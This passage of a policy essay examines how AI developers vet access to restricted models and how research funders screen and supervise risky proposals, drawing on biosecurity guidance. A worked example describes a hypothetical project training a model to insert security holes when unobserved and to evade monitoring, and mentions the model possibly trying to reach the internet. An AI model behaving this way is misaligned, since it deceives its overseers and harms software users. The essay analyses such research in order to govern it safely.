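Private companies now decide who may do some kinds of research with the best tools, and they need not justify a refusal. A company may favour large customers or be slow to admit a critic, and outsiders could not easily tell. The argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they are responsible for their products and know the dangers best. Competition helps a little, since the researcher whom OpenAI turned away could keep working with Anthropic's models. It helps less in biology, where both companies gave access to institutions first.

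Affiliation is a crude substitute for competence, because a careless employee of a famous university can pass an affiliation check that a careful independent researcher fails. The companies use it for practical reasons. An institution has a reputation to lose and can discipline its staff, and checking one organisation takes less work than checking 75 people. These reasons justify asking independent researchers for more evidence, but not denying them any way to supply it, as OpenAI's biology form does.

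Monitoring exposes researchers' unpublished work. Forrester reported that all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must be stored for 30 days, and warned that safety monitoring now sat close to possible government access. In security research, the stored traffic may describe unfixed flaws. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 serious flaws in the core of a single operating system. A store of such findings from many customers would be a valuable target for attackers. Anthropic has developed a system that keeps the data on computers the customer controls and by default leaves any human review to the customer. The system is for organisations, so freelance programmers would have less privacy than its users.

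When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it without applying for access or having their use logged. Criminals refused by OpenAI can use these open-weight models, as can honest outsiders. Vetting still has some value while restricted models are clearly better, because defenders can use them to repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Long queues for approval leave defenders less time to do this, and the case for restricting a model becomes very weak once an open-weight model can do the same things.

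### Public vetting and common standards

Governments already take part in overseeing restricted models. Anthropic developed its life-sciences programme with the US government, and the two review every application for Specialized Access together. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to American and British government institutes so that they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards. That evaluation does not vet the model's users.

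Security-testing firms also have something close to a common standard. Anthropic accepts outside accreditations as evidence, including CHECK, a British government scheme. An equivalent for individuals could require a practical examination and a named, experienced person who agrees to supervise the applicant, and every developer could recognise it.

Bloomfield and colleagues make the fullest proposal for a public body, but their Pathogen Data Board would cover data rather than models. A similar body for AI models could publish the numbers of approvals and refusals, which the companies do not publish.

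A single national body for vetting users might also be slow, as registration for select agents can be, and it might exclude foreigners for political reasons. Anyone it refused would have nowhere else to apply. A more cautious arrangement would leave daily decisions to the companies, which can see how people use their models, and give the public body the power to set minimum criteria and hear appeals.

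## What funders can check before and after a grant

A funder often meets a newcomer before the work begins, when there is no restricted model or dangerous microbe to control access to yet. It can also make a grant conditional on rules that no law requires the applicant to follow, as the NIH did in 1976 with its rules on recombinant DNA.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guidance

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* sets out three steps for organisations that fund life-science research. The funder starts them after its scientific reviewers have drawn up a shortlist, to avoid assessing the hazards of proposals that would be rejected anyway.

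In the first step, rapid screening, the funder sets aside purely computational work, for which NTI has not finished its guidance. It then checks whether a laboratory proposal involves a pathogen known to be capable of causing an epidemic, a change likely to make a biological agent much more harmful, or an agent whose ability to spread is unknown. If so, the proposal moves to the second step. Otherwise, it goes through the usual safety and ethics checks.

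In the second step, the funder assesses the project in detail, and may need more information from the principal investigator to do so. The funder considers how severe an accident or misuse could be, for example whether the altered microbe might resist vaccines or escape detection. It then considers how likely harm is, given the planned procedures, the laboratory's containment level, the skill of its safety staff and the institution's record. Finally, it looks for a safer experiment that would produce similar knowledge, or another way to spend the money that would do as much for public health.

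Work that could cause widespread harm should go ahead only if the applicant can do it safely, securely and responsibly, and has reduced the remaining risk. The research must also promise substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan for sharing them fairly. There must be no safer research that could achieve the same end.

In the third step, if the funder still wants to pay, it agrees on precautions with the applicant. It checks that a qualified biosafety officer has approved the laboratory and the proposal, and that money has been budgeted for safety. The applicant supplies a security plan, a plan for reviewing sensitive results before publication, and a plan to stop work and tell the funder if the work produces an unexpected dangerous finding. An applicant without a plan for stopping must write one before the work begins. If safety staff or equipment are missing,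 the funder can help pay for them or decline the proposal.

A funder who asked the question about safety staff might have learned that the biosafety officer at Texas A&M had no training in biosafety. But NTI's questions about likelihood do not cover the researcher's experience, so funders could overlook a newcomer at a well-run university. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), a voluntary pledge for funders, partly addresses this by suggesting that they also review researchers' experience and safety training.

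The Compact also suggests duties to write into the grant agreement. Grantees would follow the relevant safety rules, report accidents and near misses, and tell the funder if a change of plan created a new risk. The funder could review publications, inspect laboratories, and suspend or end the grant after a major violation. These are examples, and each funder decides how to carry out the pledge. BioSpectrum Asia's *International Bio Funders Compact launches in Australia to integrate biosecurity* (2024) lists the founding signatories as NTI, two other funds and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine development.

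### Two AI proposals

Suppose a foundation shortlists two proposals from people who are new to AI safety. A statistician wants to measure how accurately a small public model estimates the chance that its answers are right. Two software engineers, who have just founded a non-profit, want $600,000 to train a capable open-weight model to insert security holes into code whenever its input suggests that nobody is checking. They would then test whether monitoring software catches the model doing this.

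Both proposals get the same answer to NTI's first screening question, because both are purely computational. A funder could adapt the three biological triggers to check whether a project involves a model known to have dangerous abilities, training likely to make a model more harmful, or a model whose abilities nobody has measured. The statistician's project involves none of these and returns to ordinary review within minutes. The engineers' project clearly meets the second trigger and moves to detailed assessment, where some of the biological questions work better than others.

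| Biological question | Answer for the engineers' model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Could it spread widely? | Only if someone copies the weights or the model reaches other computers | Partial |
| Will it be harder to detect? | Yes, because the training teaches it to hide flaws | Good |
| What is the laboratory's containment level? | Biosafety levels do not apply to computers, so the funder must ask how the team will isolate the model | Poor |
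| How skilled are the safety staff? | The team has none unless it hires a security specialist | Good |
| What is the institution's record? | It is new and has no record, good or bad | Poor |
| Is there a safer way to learn the same thing? | Possibly, with a weaker model or a harmless mark in the code | Good |
| Will public health benefit soon? | No, though software users might benefit later | Poor |

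The question about safer alternatives is probably the most useful. If the model inserted a harmless but inconspicuous phrase instead of a security hole, the engineers could test much of their monitoring without creating a hazard. They might fairly object that a real flaw is harder to spot, but the foundation could still pay for the harmless version first.

For the third step, the foundation might require a named security specialist and ask an outsider to try to break out of the isolated system before training starts. It could also forbid the engineers from publishing the weights. The plan for stopping the work needs more thought than in biology, because newcomers may not know which results should alarm them. The foundation and the engineers could agree in advance on specific signs that they should stop, such as the model inserting flaws in tasks unlike those it trained on, or trying to reach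 the internet.

The funder CEPI already has a form, *AI tool risk identification* (2026), on which applicants assess their own AI tools. They score the tool from 1 to 4 on how much it would help an expert to cause harm, how far it would lower the barriers for a non-expert, and how autonomously it works. They also score its risks against its benefits from 1 to 5 and describe its safeguards. CEPI can then ask for more information, reject the project, send it for further review, approve it with extra oversight or accept it as it stands. It may also require an outside evaluation or limits on who can use the tool.

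CEPI designed this form for vaccine research, and most of its questions are about people misusing a tool. The engineers could honestly give low scores for both experts and non-experts, since a criminal has little need for a deceptive model to write bad code. The risk of the model itself doing damage would appear mainly under autonomy. The form also has no question about whether the applicants have handled a hazardous model before, though adding one would take only a line.

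### What governments require

Applicants to Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, must complete a table of yes-or-no questions about security, including possible misuse of their results. According to *Security Appraisal* (Misiak, 2026), a European Commission official's presentation for applicants, the Commission and national security experts review in detail every proposal on a topic the Commission has marked as security-sensitive. Other proposals get this detailed review only if an initial screening finds a likely problem.

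The reviewers may find no concern, set conditions or reject the proposal. Conditions, such as keeping some results confidential, become part of the grant contract. Reviewers can reject applicants who lack the experience or skills to handle classified information at the required level. This requirement tests applicants' competence in protecting secrets but not in working safely.

Applicants address misuse that has no security aspect in a separate ethics self-assessment. The AI checklist in the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) gives "covert or deceptive AI" as an example of a further ethical issue. The two engineers would therefore have to explain their project and supply a detailed risk assessment, with a plan to reduce the risks during development and deployment and afterwards. NTI's screening questions do not cover this hazard, so a funder using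 them would have to rely on its own rules.

Both European forms depend first on the applicant noticing a danger. To help with this, the European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021) lists questions, such as what would happen if the results fell into the wrong hands. It also suggests remedies, including compulsory safety training, dummy data and an independent adviser. An applicant who breaks the resulting conditions may lose some or all of the grant.

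American agencies have recently begun to require research-security training before people apply for grants. Since 2 December 2025, the National Science Foundation's *Important Notice No. 149* has required all senior and key staff on a proposal to have completed the training in the previous 12 months. Both they and their institution must certify this. The Department of Energy had introduced the requirement in May 2025 (University of Maine, *Training for Research Security*). The NIH followed on 25 May 2026 (Fogarty International Center, *Applicant news—research security training required in 2026*, 2025) and NASA on 5 August (Marshall University, *NASA Research Security Training Requirement Effective August 5, 2026*).

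The course takes about an hour, and universities have a strong reason to enforce it. Rutgers (2026), for example, will not submit a proposal to the National Science Foundation if any of the key people have missed the training. But Portland State University's *Research Security* describes the purpose as protecting American research and intellectual property from foreign governments, and the course does not teach safety skills such as cleaning up a spill. Still, the requirement shows that funders can make thousands of applicants take a short course at little cost, and they could use the same system to teach applicants about hazards.

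Britain checks some foreign students and researchers before they can get a visa. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), run by the Foreign Office, they need a certificate to work on subjects that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons. Citizens of certain countries, including the United States, are exempt. The government decides, not the funder, but a project may have to start without someone the grant was meant to pay for.

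A minister told Parliament in January 2026 that applications to the Academic Technology Approval Scheme rose from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025 (Hansard, 2026). A letter from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office puts the 2017 figure at 19,300, which would make the increase about 80% rather than a doubling. The Foreign Office received 33,945 applications between 1 January and 13 November 2025, and 670 of them (2%) took longer than the target of 30 working days, according to Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025).

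Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, reported worse delays, of up to six months, and said that a tenth of the university's ATAS students had their start dates affected. She also said that universities had lost researchers to other countries while they waited. Both accounts can be true, since a certificate that arrives within the target may still come too late for the start of a course.

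The scheme's effectiveness is harder to judge. Citing national security, the government would not release how many Chinese applicants it had approved and refused, according to Parallel Parliament. In 2011 the information regulator had allowed it to withhold a breakdown of refusals (ICO, *Foreign and Commonwealth Office*, 2011). Outsiders therefore know how long applicants wait, but not how often they are refused or whether those refused were dangerous.

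### Supervision after the award

A funder can still influence newcomers' work after approving a grant. Funders already use or recommend most of the measures below, but no funder seems to have published a comparison of accidents with and without them. The case for each measure is based on how it should work and on past failures.

An experienced supervisor would address the newcomer's weakness most directly. Horizon Europe comes close to requiring one for projects that involve classified information, which must have a named security officer and an advisory board. For difficult projects, the Commission also recommends independent ethics advisers who report to both the funder and the researchers. American universities must certify to the National Science Foundation that they have a plan covering mentor training. None of these measures requires a supervisor who has handled the particular hazard.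 Hiring such a supervisor for the two engineers for half a day a week would cost a tenth of a senior salary, but finding someone with the time may be harder than finding the money.

Paying a grant in stages lets the funder stop before the most dangerous part of a project. In a simple version of this, Canadian federal funders require ethics approval before they release the money, but not when researchers apply, according to *Ethics and integrity* from Canada's industry department, ISED. The foundation could pay the engineers $100,000 to build an isolated system and train the harmless version of their model, then release the other $500,000 once an outsider had tested the isolation. However, if the team spent $50,000 a month and had nothing else to do, a two-week review would waste about $23,000.

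Publication review addresses the risk from dangerous knowledge, which remains even when the experiment goes well. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, designed for its biosecurity centre. Scientists and managers assess a project before, during and after the work, scoring the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales. The combined score places the project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. A risky project may continue without publishing its methods, and an extremely risky one may have to stop. An independent body oversees the judgements.

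The RAND team gives no results from using the system. It reports that slow, opaque government reviews had left few biosecurity projects under review, so a funder should set a deadline for reviews. A deadline also matters because scientists build careers on publications, and a newcomer has fewer earlier papers to rely on during a delay.

Each incident report costs little and could help supply the figures on near misses that all these fields lack. The Compact recommends incident reporting, and the Commission tells grantees to contact it immediately if an unexpected ethical issue arises. But a grantee who fears losing the money may keep quiet, as Texas A&M's officials did, and the Compact pairs its reporting clause with a threat to end funding. A funder could reduce the incentive to keep quiet by promising to end grants for concealing incidents, but never solely for reporting them promptly and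 honestly.

Some funders pay for training or safety work. Coefficient Giving directs people who want to move into biosecurity to a separate career-change programme. CEPI may pay for measures to reduce a project's risks, and the Compact suggests setting aside part of each grant for safety. These partly address Myers's complaint that hardly any funder pays scientists to adjust to a new field, though support for a career change may not include practice with a hazard. If each engineer earned $150,000 a year, two weeks of paid training for both would cost about $11,500 in salary, or 2% of their grant, plus the course fee.

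No funder appears to have limited how fast a grantee may hire. A limit would make most sense as a ratio of newcomers to experienced staff. Suppose an organisation starts with four experienced people, and newcomers count as experienced after a year. If it may hire one newcomer for each experienced person, it could employ eight people in the first year and 16 in the second. If it may hire one newcomer for every two experienced people, it could employ six and then nine. The stricter ratio would delay useful work, and the organisation might avoid the delay by hiring experienced people away from other laboratories.

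### Objections

Funders already complain that they have too few reviewers, but screening proposals first considerably reduces the problem. If a funder spends 15 minutes on each of 200 shortlisted proposals, screening takes about seven working days. If ten of them then need a two-day assessment, the total is 27 days, compared with 400 for assessing every proposal in detail. Even the 12 days Coefficient took to approve an AI safety grant would have left time for a two-day check. The time saved depends on screeners who can recognise a hazard in a newcomer's description of it, so a funder should probably use its most experienced people for screening and not keep them all for the detailed assessments.

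Small applicants have a stronger complaint, because safety has fixed costs. A $20,000 outside test of an isolated computer system would take up a fifth of a $100,000 grant but only 1% of a $2 million one. It would be better for the funder to pay, as NTI suggests when a laboratory lacks safety staff, than to exempt small organisations, which are often the newest. Governments can also require less paperwork from smaller institutions. An NIH notice described in UMBC's *Implementation of NIH Research Security Policies* would have required full research-security programmes only at institutions with more than $50 million a year in federal support. The NIH later withdrew the notice, according to UCSF.

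Checks by nationality do not measure competence. An American who has never worked with a hazardous material needs no ATAS certificate, while a specialist from a country without an exemption may wait months for one. The British government defends the checks on the grounds that nobody can recover sensitive knowledge once it reaches a hostile state. Keeping that knowledge from hostile states is a reasonable aim for a security check, and a test of laboratory skill would not serve it. But it would be a mistake to treat a certificate as evidence that its holder works safely, or to assume that an exempt applicant needs no other check. The loyalty investigations of atomic energy fellows also left competence unchecked.

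A refused applicant can also apply to other funders. If five funders judged a dangerous proposal independently and each had an 80% chance of refusing it, there would still be a 67% chance that at least one would fund it. The Compact suggests that funders share records of research they have declined for safety reasons. This would alert later funders to hazards they might have missed, but one mistaken refusal could then hurt an applicant's chances with every funder, and the records might describe dangerous ideas. Funders could limit both problems by sharing their reasons confidentially, letting applicants reply and leaving each funder to decide for itself. Shared records would not affect the engineers if they paid for the computing themselves.
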